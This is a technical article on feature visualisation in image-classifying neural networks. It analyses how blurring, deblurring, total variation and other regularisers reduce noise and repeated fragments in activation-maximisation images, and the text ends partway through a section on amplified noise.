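# Blurring, deblurring and gradient masking in feature visualisation: what they make clearer and what they cost

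## Why optimised images fill with noise and repeated fragments

Feature visualisation is a way of studying a neural network by making pictures. A researcher chooses one part of the network, starts from an image of random noise, and adjusts the pixels step by step until that part responds strongly. The finished image should show what the part responds to, such as a curve, a patch of fur or the front of a car. Most of this work concerns convolutional networks trained to classify images using large sets of labelled photographs such as ImageNet, and most of the methods date from 2015 to 2018.

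Optimisation alone produces images full of fine static and scraps of objects. Much of the field's effort has gone into filters and constraints that reduce these faults, but researchers disagree about whether the cleaner images still show what the network responds to.

### Units, activations and the gradient

A convolutional network takes an image as a grid of numbers. Many early studies used a version of AlexNet whose input is 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, or 154,587 numbers in total. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the output of the layer below, and the outputs of one filter at every position form a channel. The last layer has one output per class, such as "ostrich" or "bell pepper". The *unit* a researcher chooses to study can be one neuron at one position, a whole channel (usually averaged over its positions), or one class output. Its *activation*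 is its value for a given input.

One way to study a unit is to collect the photographs that activate it most. But if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone does not show whether the bird or the branch is responsible. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) defend building images from scratch because optimisation can separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause.

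The building method is activation maximisation, which Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others introduced in 2009. Its core is one line:

x ← x + η∇a(x)

Here x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activation, and η is a small step size. The gradient ∇a(x) has one entry for each colour value in the image, giving the rate at which the activation changes as that value increases. Activation maximisation uses the same calculus as training, but it changes the image and keeps the network's weights fixed. The researcher starts from noise, computes the gradient, adds a small multiple of it to the image and repeats, stopping at a chosen activation or after a set number of steps. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps for most of their images.

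To a first approximation, one step raises the activation by η times the sum of the squared gradient entries, so every pixel with a non-zero entry contributes. The rule has no term for what the image looks like. A change that no camera would record counts as much as one that sharpens a beak if both raise the activation equally.

### Spatial frequency

To describe the noise in these pictures, we need the idea of spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image, measured in cycles per pixel. In a photograph of a beach, the sky might pale towards the horizon over hundreds of pixels, so its frequency is close to zero. A fence with one white slat every 20 pixels has a frequency of 0.05, and a deckchair weave that repeats every four pixels has a frequency of 0.25. The finest possible pattern is a row of alternating black and white pixels, which has a frequency of 0.5 because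 a full cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark one.

Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, which correspond to large smooth areas, and only a little in fine detail. Unconstrained activation maximisation instead produces images dominated by high frequencies.

### Two different faults

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, started from a random image and followed the gradient to increase the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but to a person it looked like high-frequency static. Tuning the step size does not remove this noise. Olah and colleagues found that very long runs tend to bring out some of what the unit detects, but noise still dominates the image.

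The other fault is poor composition. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) describe images with several ostrich heads and no bodies, or eyes without faces. Each fragment may be recognisable, but together they don't form a whole animal.

Smoothing can remove the noise but leave the repeated fragments, so it makes sense to treat the two separately. The 2019 survey by the same three researchers covers penalties on fine detail, random shifts of the image and colour corrections. It concludes that these methods fix only the image's local statistics, so pieces of bell pepper, for example, are still scattered across the picture.

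Repetition is hardly a fault when the objective is a channel's average activation over positions. Each copy of the pattern raises the average, so a tiled image is close to the true maximum. Repetition is harder to explain for a class output, since the training photographs mostly show one object near the centre.

Suppose that after some steps a faint ostrich head has appeared on the left of the image. The gradient at those pixels points towards a stronger head. On the blank right side the gradient is smaller but seldom zero, because the network applies its beak and eye filters at every position, and a trace of a beak there would also raise the "ostrich" output. The update makes both changes, so the right side gains a trace of a head, which the next gradient strengthens too. Nguyen and colleagues (2016) attribute the repeated fragments to this process, in which each step both intensifies the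 ostriches already in the image and draws new fragments, and the two effects cannot be separated in the gradient.

Updating each pixel separately makes the repetition worse, because adding a second beak changes only one small patch, while drawing a body that fits the first head requires hundreds of distant pixels to change together. Nguyen and colleagues also suspected that different areas of one image move towards different versions of the class, such as a red pepper in one area and a green pepper in another.

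Although optimised images fill with repeated fragments, the evidence suggests that the network has some representation of whole objects and not only their parts. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, obtained beetles with structure spanning more than 100 pixels using only simple hand-made constraints. Nguyen and colleagues (2016) obtained far more coherent objects by starting the ascent from the average of 15 similar photographs, and they took this as a sign that classifiers encode global structure. Their result is weaker evidence than it seems, because an average of photographs already supplies a layout. They also raised the possibility that the ascent was recovering one or more of the original photographs from the average.

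### Where the noise comes from

Convolutional networks shrink the image as it passes through them. A convolution with stride 2 moves its filter two pixels at a time, which halves the image's width and height. Pooling layers replace each small block with its largest value (max pooling) or its mean (average pooling). Olah and colleagues attributed much of the noise to these operations, each of which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient as it passes back to the pixels.

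*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show how a filter's stride can create a high-frequency pattern in the gradient. It applies a 2 by 2 filter, with weights 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row, to a 16 by 16 image of ones at stride 2, then sums the outputs. The filter's positions don't overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one weight, which is its gradient. In every 2 by 2 block, three pixels get +1 and the fourth gets −1. This pattern repeats every two pixels, the highest frequency the grid can represent (0.5 cycles per pixel), whatever the image contains. At stride 1, each pixel away from the border would be multiplied by all four weights, so the gradient there would be a uniform 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

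Other filter sizes also add unevenness. With a filter three pixels wide and a stride of 2, some pixels in a row fall under two filter positions and their neighbours under only one. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah point out in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (2016) that in two dimensions the imbalance grows to a factor of four. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes an extreme case, found in some standard networks, in which a 1 by 1 filter with stride 2 uses only a quarter of its input positions and sends no gradient to the rest. Max pooling sends the gradient only to the pixel with the largest value in each block, and the location of that pixel varies from block to block. Odena and colleagues believed that this produces the less orderly static that accompanies the checkerboards.

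An experiment by Odena and colleagues supports this account. They ran DeepDream, a 2015 Google method that activates a whole layer at once, with the network held at one position over the image, and got severe artefacts. The artefacts shrank when they moved the network to a new position at each step. We would expect this if the pattern were locked to the network's grid, because a one-pixel shift puts the peaks of one step on the troughs of another, and they partly cancel.

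The second is a set of measurements by Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*. They followed the gradient backwards through two common classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and measured its high-frequency content at each layer. This content jumped at each max-pooling step. Replacing max pooling with average pooling cut it sharply, though some remained, which they thought might come from strides. In VGG16, max pooling with a stride of 1 added less than with a stride of 2, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made no clear difference. An untrained ResNet50 showed the same profile as the trained one, so the architecture alone can produce the effect. These measurements are of single gradients computed for attribution maps, which mark the pixels that mattered to one decision. A visualisation accumulates thousands of gradients, and the paper did not measure how much of the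 high-frequency content remains after that.

Yosinski and colleagues had offered a different explanation in 2015, based on the statistics of the first layer, where filters respond to patches of colour and to coarse and fine edges. Averaged over the ImageNet validation photographs and four separately trained networks, the five lowest-frequency edge filters had a mean activation of 90, and the five highest-frequency ones had a mean of 5.4. This roughly 17-fold difference probably reflects the shortage of fine detail in photographs. If a second-layer unit combines both kinds of signal, the fine-detail signal needs a larger weight to matter as much as the coarse one, in this simple picture about 17 times larger. The backward pass multiplies by the same weights, so the gradient that reaches the pixels contains a surplus of fine detail, which gradient ascent adds to the image.

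Yosinski and colleagues offered this as "only one tentative explanation". They had not checked whether the weights really differ in this way, or altered them to see whether the noise went away. The argument also assumes that a filter's mean activation fairly represents its whole distribution, and its figures came from a manuscript still in preparation. The untrained ResNet50 is evidence against this being the main cause, because random weights have not been trained to compensate for anything. The proposed effect could still add to the noise in trained networks.

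The checkerboard explanation is the better supported of the two, but Olah and colleagues wrote that they didn't fully understand why the patterns form, though strides and pooling seemed to be an important part of the answer.

### The link to adversarial examples

Activation maximisation can also start from a photograph. Changing a photograph of a school bus to increase the network's "ostrich" output can produce an image that the network classifies as an ostrich but that still looks like a bus to people. Such an image is called an adversarial example. The static in a feature visualisation seems to be the same phenomenon with a different starting point, and Olah and colleagues treat unregularised visualisations as adversarial examples.

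Yosinski and colleagues cite a common explanation for both, which is that networks behave almost linearly over small distances. Tiny changes to each of an image's 154,587 values, all in the direction that raises the activation, add up to a large increase without producing a visible object. Odena and colleagues wondered whether checkerboard gradients make networks easier to attack by concentrating sensitivity on a few pixels, but they had not investigated it.

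If the link holds, the static is more than an optimisation failure, because the unit does respond to it. A regulariser, such as the blur that Yosinski and colleagues applied between steps, rules out images that would activate the unit because nothing like them occurs in photographs. That is a reasonable aim, but it means the resulting image depends partly on the regulariser. Some units, including high-low frequency detectors, also respond to fine detail in ordinary photographs.

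### Three tests of a faithful image

An image's clarity can come from the network or from the constraint that cleaned it up, and inspecting the image does not show which. An image is *faithful* if it shows what drives the unit on ordinary inputs, and researchers have three ways to check this.

The **activation test** is the simplest. It compares the unit's activation on the finished image with its activations on photographs. An image that fails has lost whatever the unit responds to, perhaps because the filter was too strong. Passing means little, though, because even the static with no pepper in it passes easily. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) notes that visualisations usually activate units far more strongly than natural images do.

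In the **prediction test**, used in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants see reference images for a unit, then pick which of two new photographs activates it strongly. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so any accuracy above that measures what the references conveyed. Using natural exemplars as the references instead gives a baseline for synthetic images.

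The **processing test** leaves people out. Geirhos and colleagues visualised class outputs, because the right answer for those is known in advance, and recorded the activations that each image caused in every layer. They then measured how closely the pattern for a "cat" visualisation matched the pattern for cat photographs, using a rank correlation. Two reference points set the scale. Photographs of the same class define 1, and photographs of different classes define 0. With s for similarity, the score in a layer is

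(s(visualisation, same class) − s(different classes)) / (s(same class) − s(different classes)).

A score near 0 means that this layer processes the cat visualisation no more like a cat photograph than it processes an aeroplane photograph. Geirhos and colleagues call the check necessary but not sufficient. A low score is evidence against a visualisation, but a high score does not guarantee that the visualisation explains the unit.

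## Blurring the image between steps: Yosinski and colleagues, 2015

Static consists of high spatial frequencies, which a Gaussian blur weakens. Yosinski and colleagues blurred the image repeatedly during the ascent. This weakens the static from each step before later steps can add to it, while broad shapes pass through the blur almost intact and keep growing. Blurring only the finished image leaves little behind, because many of the ascent's steps have already gone into producing static.

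### The update rule

Yosinski and colleagues started from the usual way of writing a constrained search, which looks for the image that makes a(x) − R(x) as large as possible, where R is a penalty on unnatural images. In practice they swapped the penalty for an operation r that follows every step:

x ← r(x + η∇a(x))

The part in brackets is ordinary activation maximisation, and r turns its result into a slightly more regular image. This is easy to add to existing code and allows more than a penalty does, because some operations don't correspond to any penalty. The four operations they tried were shrinking every pixel value by a fixed fraction (decay), Gaussian blur, and two kinds of clipping, which set unimportant pixels to zero.

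For the blur, r replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weight of a neighbour at distance d is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²). Along a single row, with a width σ of one pixel, the new value is the sum of 40% of the pixel's old value, 24% of the value of each adjacent pixel and about 5% of the value of each pixel two places away. If the row alternates between 1 and −1, the light and dark pixels nearly cancel, and the pattern's amplitude falls to about 1.4% of its original value. A bright patch 50 pixels wide hardly changes except at its border.

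Blurring takes more computation than the other three operations, so Yosinski and colleagues added a setting for the number of steps between blurs. One wider blur can replace several narrower ones, because n blurs of width σ have the same effect as one blur of width σ√n. For example, four blurs of width 0.5 equal one blur of width 1.0. This is only approximate during an ascent, because the image changes a little between blurs, but they expected the result to be similar.

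### Three hundred settings, judged by eye

Blur has two settings (width and frequency of use) and the other three operations have one each, so there are five numbers to choose. Yosinski and colleagues first varied each operation on its own, from no effect to a very strong one. Each helped somewhat, but too much decay made the optimisation fail, and too much clipping made the images harder to interpret. Preliminary experiments suggested that combining the operations worked better, so they drew 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the resulting images and kept four combinations that complemented each other. The network was nearly identical to AlexNet, and they had trained it on ImageNet.

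| Decay per step | Blur width in pixels | Steps between blurs | Pixels clipped to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | the 50% with the smallest values |
| 0.3 | no blur | – | the 20% with the smallest values |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | none |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | the 90% that contribute least to the activation |

They compared the four combinations on the "gorilla" output. The one with strong decay and no blur gave fine, high-frequency patterns, while the one that clipped the smaller half of the pixels left a few important regions on an empty background. They preferred the combination with a blur of width 1.0 every four steps, almost no decay and no clipping, which tends to give broad, low-frequency patterns. They used it for most of their class images and for all the hidden units they showed, though they thought a viewer often learns more from seeing all four styles together.

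The researchers judged success only by how the pictures looked to them. They reported that one can guess the class of an output unit from a set of its images "in nearly every case", but they described no experiment with outside viewers, and they hand-picked the hidden-unit images in the main part of the paper. They did publish one image for every filter in all five convolutional layers, and put nine images for each unit online, so readers could check how typical the chosen ones were. A more serious problem is that they kept four styles out of 300 because they looked good, which favours settings that produce familiar shapes.

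One observation in the paper does bear on whether the images are faithful. A channel in the fifth convolutional layer responded most strongly to dog faces, and none of the nine photographs that activated it most contained a flower. Its optimised images, however, showed traces of flowers. When the researchers ran the network on live webcam video, the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. This is a single channel, and the flowers were only partly visible in the optimised images, but the observation does check a visualisation against the channel's response to an ordinary input.

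### The penalty inside the blur

Olah and colleagues observe in *Feature Visualization* that blurring an image at each step is equivalent to adding a penalty that depends on spatial frequency. We can derive that penalty, and its size explains much about the images.

A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies the part of the image at frequency f by its frequency response,

b(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²).

A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies detail of spatial frequency f by b = exp(−2π²σ²f²), which is 1 for a uniform area and falls towards 0 as the detail gets finer. Repeating the blur n times multiplies the detail by bⁿ = exp(−2π²(nσ²)f²), the same as a single blur of width σ√n.

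Let X be the strength of the image at one frequency and G the strength of the gradient at that frequency. Suppose for now that G stays the same from step to step. The ascent adds ηG and the blur multiplies the total by b:

X ← b(X + ηG)

X grows until the blur removes exactly as much as the step adds. At that point X = b(X + ηG), which rearranges to

X = η · b/(1 − b) · G.

So the gradient at a given frequency can build up to b/(1 − b) steps' worth. The table below gives this factor for a blur of width 1 at every step. The same formula works for decay if b is the fraction that survives each step, so a decay of 0.3 gives 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

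| Frequency | Pattern repeats every | Share surviving one blur | Steps' worth that builds up with blur | With decay of 0.3 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 pixels | 0.82 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 4 pixels | 0.29 | 0.41 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 pixels | 0.007 | 0.007 | 2.3 |

The formula treats the bell curve as continuous. On a pixel grid, the response at 0.5 is about 0.014, as in the alternating row above. Either value is small enough to remove a checkerboard that repeats every two pixels.

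With a blur of width 1, a pattern that repeats every ten pixels can build up to more than 600 times the strength of that checkerboard if their gradients are equal. Decay shrinks all frequencies equally, so it limits the strength of the static but not its proportion in the image. This is consistent with Yosinski and colleagues' finding that fine patterns remained under strong decay without blur.

To find the matching penalty, suppose that we drop the blur and subtract ½λX² from the objective at each frequency. Ascent then comes to rest where the gradient and the pull of the penalty balance, at G = λX. This is the same resting point as before if

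λ(f) = (1 − b)/(ηb) = (exp(2π²σ²f²) − 1)/η.

This is an L2 penalty (a penalty on squared size) whose weight grows with frequency. The match does not depend on a constant gradient, which we needed only to write down the value of X. In a real ascent G changes as the image changes, but G = λX still holds wherever the blurred ascent settles.

At low frequencies λ is close to 2π²σ²f²/η, which grows with frequency in the same way as a penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring pixels. Blurring therefore affects broad shapes much as that penalty would, but it suppresses fine detail far more strongly.

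The strength of the penalty depends on the step size η as well as the width of the blur. Doubling the step size while keeping the same blur halves the penalty. The four settings in the search do not include a step size, so anyone who copies "width 1.0 every four steps" to another network may get a much stronger or weaker constraint.

The penalty is also zero at f = 0, so blurring does not change the overall colour of the image. The preferred setting's decay of 0.0001 limits the overall colour, but only at about 10,000 steps' worth of gradient, which few runs would reach. It is not surprising that Nguyen and colleagues still complained in 2016 of unnatural colours in images made with these smoothing methods.

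Blurring every fourth step has nearly the same effect on broad shapes as a narrower blur at every step, but a very different effect on static. At f = 0.1, a blur of width 1.0 every four steps lets 18.3 steps' worth of gradient build up, measured just after a blur, compared with 19.8 for a blur of width 0.5 at every step. At f = 0.5, the figures are 0.03 and 0.41, so the less frequent blur leaves less static at that point. But just before each blur, the image also contains four unblurred steps of static, all of which remains if the run stops then.

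### Patterns that survive the blur

Blurring remained in use after newer methods arrived. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) used it to study networks that had learned by trial and error to move a simulated robot arm to a target, using camera images. They tried several simple regularisers and found that Gaussian blur worked best when combined with small random changes to the image's scale and position. Some high-frequency patterns still remained, which they attributed to the strided convolutions in the networks.

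The order of operations in their published procedure may be part of the reason. Each of its 20 rounds rescales, shifts and blurs the image before adding the gradient, so the last gradient is never blurred. The factor in the formula above therefore becomes 1/(1 − b) instead of b/(1 − b), which adds exactly one step's worth at every frequency. With a blur of width 1, the factor rises from 4.6 to 5.6 at f = 0.1, but from 0.007 to about 1 at f = 0.5. Dai and colleagues did not test this, and adding a final blur would be an easy way to measure the effect.

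Some stride patterns would also survive a final blur because they are too coarse for it to remove. In the network that Yosinski and colleagues used, neighbouring positions in the fifth convolutional layer lie 16 pixels apart in the input image. Uneven gradients from a pooling step at that depth can repeat every 16 pixels, a frequency of 0.0625. At that frequency, a blur of width 1 allows about 12 steps' worth of gradient to build up, more than at any frequency in the table. Blur works well against the two-pixel checkerboards from a network's early layers, but it affects a coarse grid from a deep layer no more than any other large shape. Randomly shifting the image at each step, known as jitter, works better against such a grid, as Odena and colleagues' DeepDream experiment suggested.

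### A blur that narrows as the image forms

A wide fixed blur leaves the image with a clear overall shape but no detail, while a narrow one allows the static to return. In 2015 Audun Øygard, who published his experiments on a blog, avoided this problem by starting with a wide blur and narrowing it during the ascent. Olah and colleagues credit him with blurring the gradient, but according to his own description and code, he blurred the image.

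Øygard worked first with the class outputs of GoogLeNet, a deeper network than AlexNet. He published his code as auduno in *Notebook example of how to generate class visualizations with Caffe*, building on Google's DeepDream code with changes by Kyle McDonald. In *Drawing with GoogLeNet* (2015) he optimised two classes close together in one image, producing a gorilla that seems to play a French horn and a gibbon in human clothes. He warned that these were the best of a number of attempts, and that combinations of two animals mostly failed.

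For these pictures, Øygard narrowed the blur from 2.5 pixels to 0.78 over the first 190 steps. At 2.5 pixels, one blur halves the strength of patterns that repeat every 13 pixels and almost erases anything finer, so only large shapes can form. At 0.78, it halves patterns that repeat about every four pixels, and outlines and markings start to appear. Øygard then enlarged the image by a fifth and ran 150 more steps, enlarged it again and ran another 150, and finished with ten steps in which the width fell to 0.3, which is barely a blur. Static has little time to build up in those ten steps, and the large shapes are already in place by then.

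The code makes other changes at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the blur achieved. Each step works on a randomly placed crop of the image, which has the same effect as jitter. In the last two stages, the target also changes from GoogLeNet's final class output to class outputs attached to earlier layers. Either change could add sharp detail.

In *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016), Øygard applied the narrowing blur to hidden units in three networks. He chose a single position in a channel so that the image would show only the area that affects that position. He also replaced the network's activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input, with a version that lets a small signal through. Without this change, a blank image often gives a gradient of exactly zero and the ascent cannot start.

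The results depended heavily on the network. In VGG-S, many units in the last of the five convolutional layers gave images that he could read easily, such as a spaniel's head, a coastline, a pitched roof or a brass instrument. He counted about 50 of the 512 units that seemed to detect something about dogs, and only one that clearly detected cats. GoogLeNet's units gave more detailed images, but they looked "psychedelic", with a centre that seemed to represent the unit well and edges full of random detail. Images from VGG-16, a deeper relative of VGG-S, were much harder to interpret.

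Øygard suspected that depth was the cause. Each layer discards details such as pose and lighting, which is useful for classification, but gradient ascent has to fill those details in again. He suggested that the layers' guesses might disagree, and that the resulting "structural noise" might overwhelm the image in a deep network. He did not test this hypothesis. GoogLeNet and the VGG networks differ in much more than depth, including how their layers connect, so comparing the three networks cannot establish that depth is the cause. The comparison does show that a blur schedule that works on one network may fail on another.

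Even on VGG-S, a clear image could be missing something. One unit's image showed a well-drawn collar below a face that was only a flesh-coloured blob. Øygard thought that the network might not have learned the details of faces, or that the blob might be an artefact of his method. The image alone isn't enough to tell which is right, because a blur that removes fine facial detail would produce much the same picture as a network that never learned it.

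He could not interpret the images from other units at all. The photographs that activated these units most showed him that some detected grids and others detected out-of-focus backgrounds or the shallow focus of close-up photography. A visualisation made by blurring probably could not show that a unit responds to blur, because the viewer would take the softness for a side effect of the method.

The best evidence for narrowing the blur comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who compared several regularisers on the same type of network. A fixed blur with a small radius made classes easier to recognise but left the images too soft. Adding jitter and gradually reducing the blur radius gave results as good as those of the strongest earlier method, which combined jitter with total variation.

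They smoothed heavily at the start because this helps the ascent find an image with more overall structure. Their preliminary experiments had shown that strong smoothing tends to produce one blurry object in the centre. They then reduced the radius to remove most of the blur and used jitter to sharpen the image further. The images still had repeated fragments and unnatural colours.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison was also a matter of judgement and invited readers to decide for themselves. But they took the useful precaution of choosing classes that earlier papers had already shown, rather than those on which their own images looked best.

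### Softened edges

The outline of a bird against the sky is a sharp change in brightness, so it contains every frequency. Blurring weakens high frequencies whether they come from the outline or from static. Most of the alternatives from 2015 and 2016 were designed to smooth the image while preserving its edges.

Total variation, which Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi had already used to reconstruct images from a layer's activations, is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. If brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row of pixels, the total variation is 1 whether it rises in one jump or in ten equal steps. A penalty on squared differences, which affects broad shapes roughly as a blur does, is 1 for the jump but only 0.1 for the ten steps, so it pushes the ascent to replace edges with ramps. A total variation penalty doesn't favour ramps over edges, but it still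 penalises static heavily, because a row that alternates between 0 and 1 across ten gaps has a total variation of 10.

Mahendran and Vedaldi subtracted the penalty from the objective, whereas Nguyen and colleagues applied it in a separate step, similar to r in the update rule. After each ascent step, they ran 100 iterations of a standard algorithm to find an image that was close to the current one but had low total variation. Gaussian blur can be written in the same way, although this isn't obvious from its formula. The blurred image is the one that best balances closeness to the unblurred image against the frequency penalty derived above. Replacing that penalty with total variation changes only which images count as smooth.

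In their comparison, total variation alone gave better images than the earlier methods, including the plain blur, and adding jitter did not visibly improve them. Total variation takes more computation, because each step of the ascent needs its own small optimisation.

Nguyen and colleagues describe total variation as preserving the sharpness of edges, whereas Olah and colleagues write that both it and blurring discourage real edges along with noise. The worked example shows how both descriptions can be right. The total variation penalty depends on an edge's height, not on whether the edge is sharp or gradual, so a flat area always has a lower penalty. A single outline around a bird adds little to the penalty, while fur or feathers contain hundreds of small edges that each add to it. We should therefore expect total variation to keep outlines and flatten texture, which matters if the unit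 responds to texture.

Mike Tyka used a bilateral filter in *Class visualization with bilateral filters*, a February 2016 post that credits Øygard and McDonald with the idea of using filters as regularisers. A bilateral filter averages neighbouring pixels as a Gaussian blur does, but gives less weight to neighbours whose values are very different from the pixel's own. For example, a pixel of brightness 200 might lie on the edge of a pale object, next to a background of brightness 50. If the filter tolerates differences of about 25, a neighbour of brightness 205 gets almost its full weight and the background gets practically none. The pixel stays close to 200 and the edge stays sharp, while small fluctuations within the object average out.

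The same property is a weakness when the static is strong. If neighbouring pixels alternate between 50 and 200, the filter treats each jump as an edge and leaves the pattern unchanged. It therefore has to run early and often, while the static from each step is still faint.

Tyka's post shows GoogLeNet classes such as a leatherback turtle, a tarantula and an artichoke. He did not compare the filter with a plain blur, and Olah and colleagues thought the filter helped only slightly. For most of the images in their 2017 article, they used random shifts, scalings and rotations together with a different way of representing the image, without any blurring.

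## Alternating blur and deblur: Wang, Liu and Cheng, 2018

A bilateral filter smooths an image while trying to preserve its edges. Another way to keep detail is to blur the whole image and then deblur it. Wang, Liu and Cheng (2018) added blurring and deblurring to activation maximisation in *Visualizing deep neural network by alternately image blurring and deblurring*, and reported that the method produced recognisable images. They tested it on AlexNet, VGGNet and GoogLeNet, the classifiers used in most visualisation work at the time, and claimed that it brings out details that earlier methods usually filter away.

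The abstract has no figures to support the claim about detail, and it does not specify the filters, their widths or the order of the steps. The calculations below therefore examine blur-and-deblur pairs in general, using a Gaussian blur as the example, and do not reproduce the paper's experiments.

*Deblurring* tries to undo a known blur, while *sharpening* boosts fine detail without inverting any particular blur. Wang and colleagues describe their two operations as "totally inverse", which suggests deblurring. Taken literally, though, the phrase is puzzling, because a blur followed by its exact inverse returns the original image, static included.

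### An exact inverse leaves plain ascent

Write B for the blur and B⁻¹ for its exact inverse. Suppose that each round blurs the image x, adds a gradient step to the blurred version and then deblurs the result:

x ← B⁻¹(Bx + η∇a(Bx))

Let y = Bx be the blurred image, which is the one the network receives. Blurring both sides of the update cancels the B⁻¹ and gives

y ← y + η∇a(y).

This is activation maximisation with no regulariser, except that y starts as blurred noise instead of ordinary noise. The ascent then adds static to it as before. Moving the gradient step before the blur or after the deblurring doesn't help, because the two filters are then adjacent and cancel, so x follows plain ascent.

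So any improvement has to come from departing from this scheme. One possibility is to take a gradient step at both stages, once on the sharp image and once on the blurred one. At the blurred stage, the step taken on the sharp image has been blurred and the other has not. If the gradient has the same strength G at both stages, each round adds η(1 + b)G, where b is the share of a pattern that survives one blur. Broad shapes, with b close to 1, gain about 2ηG per round, and the finest static, with b close to 0, gains about ηG. Taking both steps therefore favours broad shapes by a factor of two at most, whereas blurring alone favours a ten-pixel pattern over a two-pixel one by a factor of more than 600.

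Many implementations also clip pixel values to the valid range after each step, as Dai and colleagues did with a range of 0 to 1. Deblurring can push values far outside that range, and once they are clipped, the next blur no longer cancels the deblurring. Clipping can do more harm than good, as the section on noise below shows.

The remaining possibility is that the deblurring is only approximate. It almost certainly is, because inverting a Gaussian blur exactly is impractical unless the blur is very narrow.

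### Blurring, then sharpening

The simplest approximate inverse is a standard sharpening filter. It blurs the image it receives, subtracts the blurred copy to isolate the fine detail, and adds that detail back once (a gain of 1). At a frequency where the blur keeps a share b, the isolated detail is 1 − b of the pattern, so sharpening multiplies the pattern by 1 + (1 − b) = 2 − b. For the blur and the sharpening together, the response is

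b(2 − b) = 1 − (1 − b)².

The right-hand side is easier to interpret. The blur removes a share 1 − b of each pattern, and the pair removes that share squared, so a small loss becomes negligible while a loss close to 100% barely changes. If the blur removes 10% of a broad pattern, the pair removes 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the blur removes 99.3% of a two-pixel pattern, the pair still removes 98.6% of it.

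The difference grows over repeated rounds. The table below shows what happens to patterns already in an image over ten rounds, with a blur of width 1 and no new gradient.

| Pattern repeats every | Share surviving one blur | After ten blurs | After ten rounds of blur and sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 pixels | 0.9 | 35% | 90% |
| 5.3 pixels | 0.5 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 4 pixels | 0.29 | 0.0004% | 0.09% |
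| 2 pixels | 0.007 | practically nothing | practically nothing |

The blur-deblur pair keeps more of the broad shapes and removes more of the fine static than a single narrower blur. A blur of width 0.75 is a fair comparison because it halves four-pixel patterns, as the pair does. Per round, that blur keeps 89% of a ten-pixel pattern and lets through 6% of the finest static, while the pair keeps 97% and lets through 1.4%. The pair does better because, as patterns get finer, its response stays close to 1 for longer and then falls more steeply. A Gaussian blur has only its width to adjust, so it can't keep more of the broad shapes without also letting through more of the static.

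During an actual ascent the gradient keeps adding new material, so survival is only part of the story. For blur alone, a steady gradient builds up to b/(1 − b) steps' worth, as the analysis of Yosinski and colleagues' method showed. Replacing b with the response of the pair gives

1/(1 − b)² − 1.

With a blur of width 1, sharpening after each blur raises the most a four-pixel pattern can build up from 0.41 steps' worth to 0.99, and the most a ten-pixel pattern can build up from 4.6 to 30. The image gains detail, but broad shapes grow more, so the four-pixel pattern falls from 9% of the strength of the ten-pixel one to about 3%. If a researcher then rescales the finished picture to a fixed contrast, it may look smoother than one made with the blur alone. This assumes equal and constant gradients at every scale, which real networks do not provide, but it shows that sharpening after each blur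 doesn't guarantee a more detailed picture.

Adding sharpening to a blur also strengthens the coarse grid patterns that come from deep layers. For a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels, the build-up rises from about 12 steps' worth to about 180. This takes a few hundred steps, but runs of more than 2,000 are common. There is therefore more reason to use jitter with sharpening, because jitter acts on exactly these grids.

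### Where the gradient step goes

The position of the gradient step doesn't affect the static when the inverse is exact, but it has a very large effect when the inverse is approximate. The gradient step can go in three places in each round of blur and sharpening. The figures below give the build-up of static in the image at the end of a round, again for a blur of width 1.

| Position of the gradient step | Ten-pixel pattern | Two-pixel pattern |
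|---|---|---|
| Before the blur | 30 | 0.015 |
| Between the blur and the sharpening | 37 | 2.0 |
| After the sharpening | 31 | 1.0 |

The broad pattern is much the same in all three cases, but the static varies by a factor of about 140. When a gradient step comes before the blur, the blur removes its static before the sharpening acts. If the step comes between the two filters, the sharpening doubles the step's static.

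This mistake is easy to make because published update rules differ. In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues applied their filter after adding the gradient. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues write the same kind of method as r(x) + η∇a(x), which leaves the latest gradient step unfiltered, as in the procedure of Dai and colleagues. Using a blur and sharpening pair as r in that formula would leave about 70 times as much two-pixel static as filtering after the gradient step. In a method that alternates two filters, the order of the steps therefore matters as much as the width of the blur.

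### Amplified noise

Photographers and astronomers have long faced the same difficulty in undoing blur. *SharpGAN*, a paper on deblurring images for smart ships, uses the usual model, in which a blurred photograph is the sharp scene averaged by the blur, plus noise. The noise enters after the blur, for example in the camera's sensor. An exact inverse divides each frequency by b, which restores the scene but also divides the noise by b.

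In a visualisation loop, the gradient step can act like sensor noise. If the step comes between the blur and the deblurring, the deblurring amplifies the step's noise even though the blur never weakened it.

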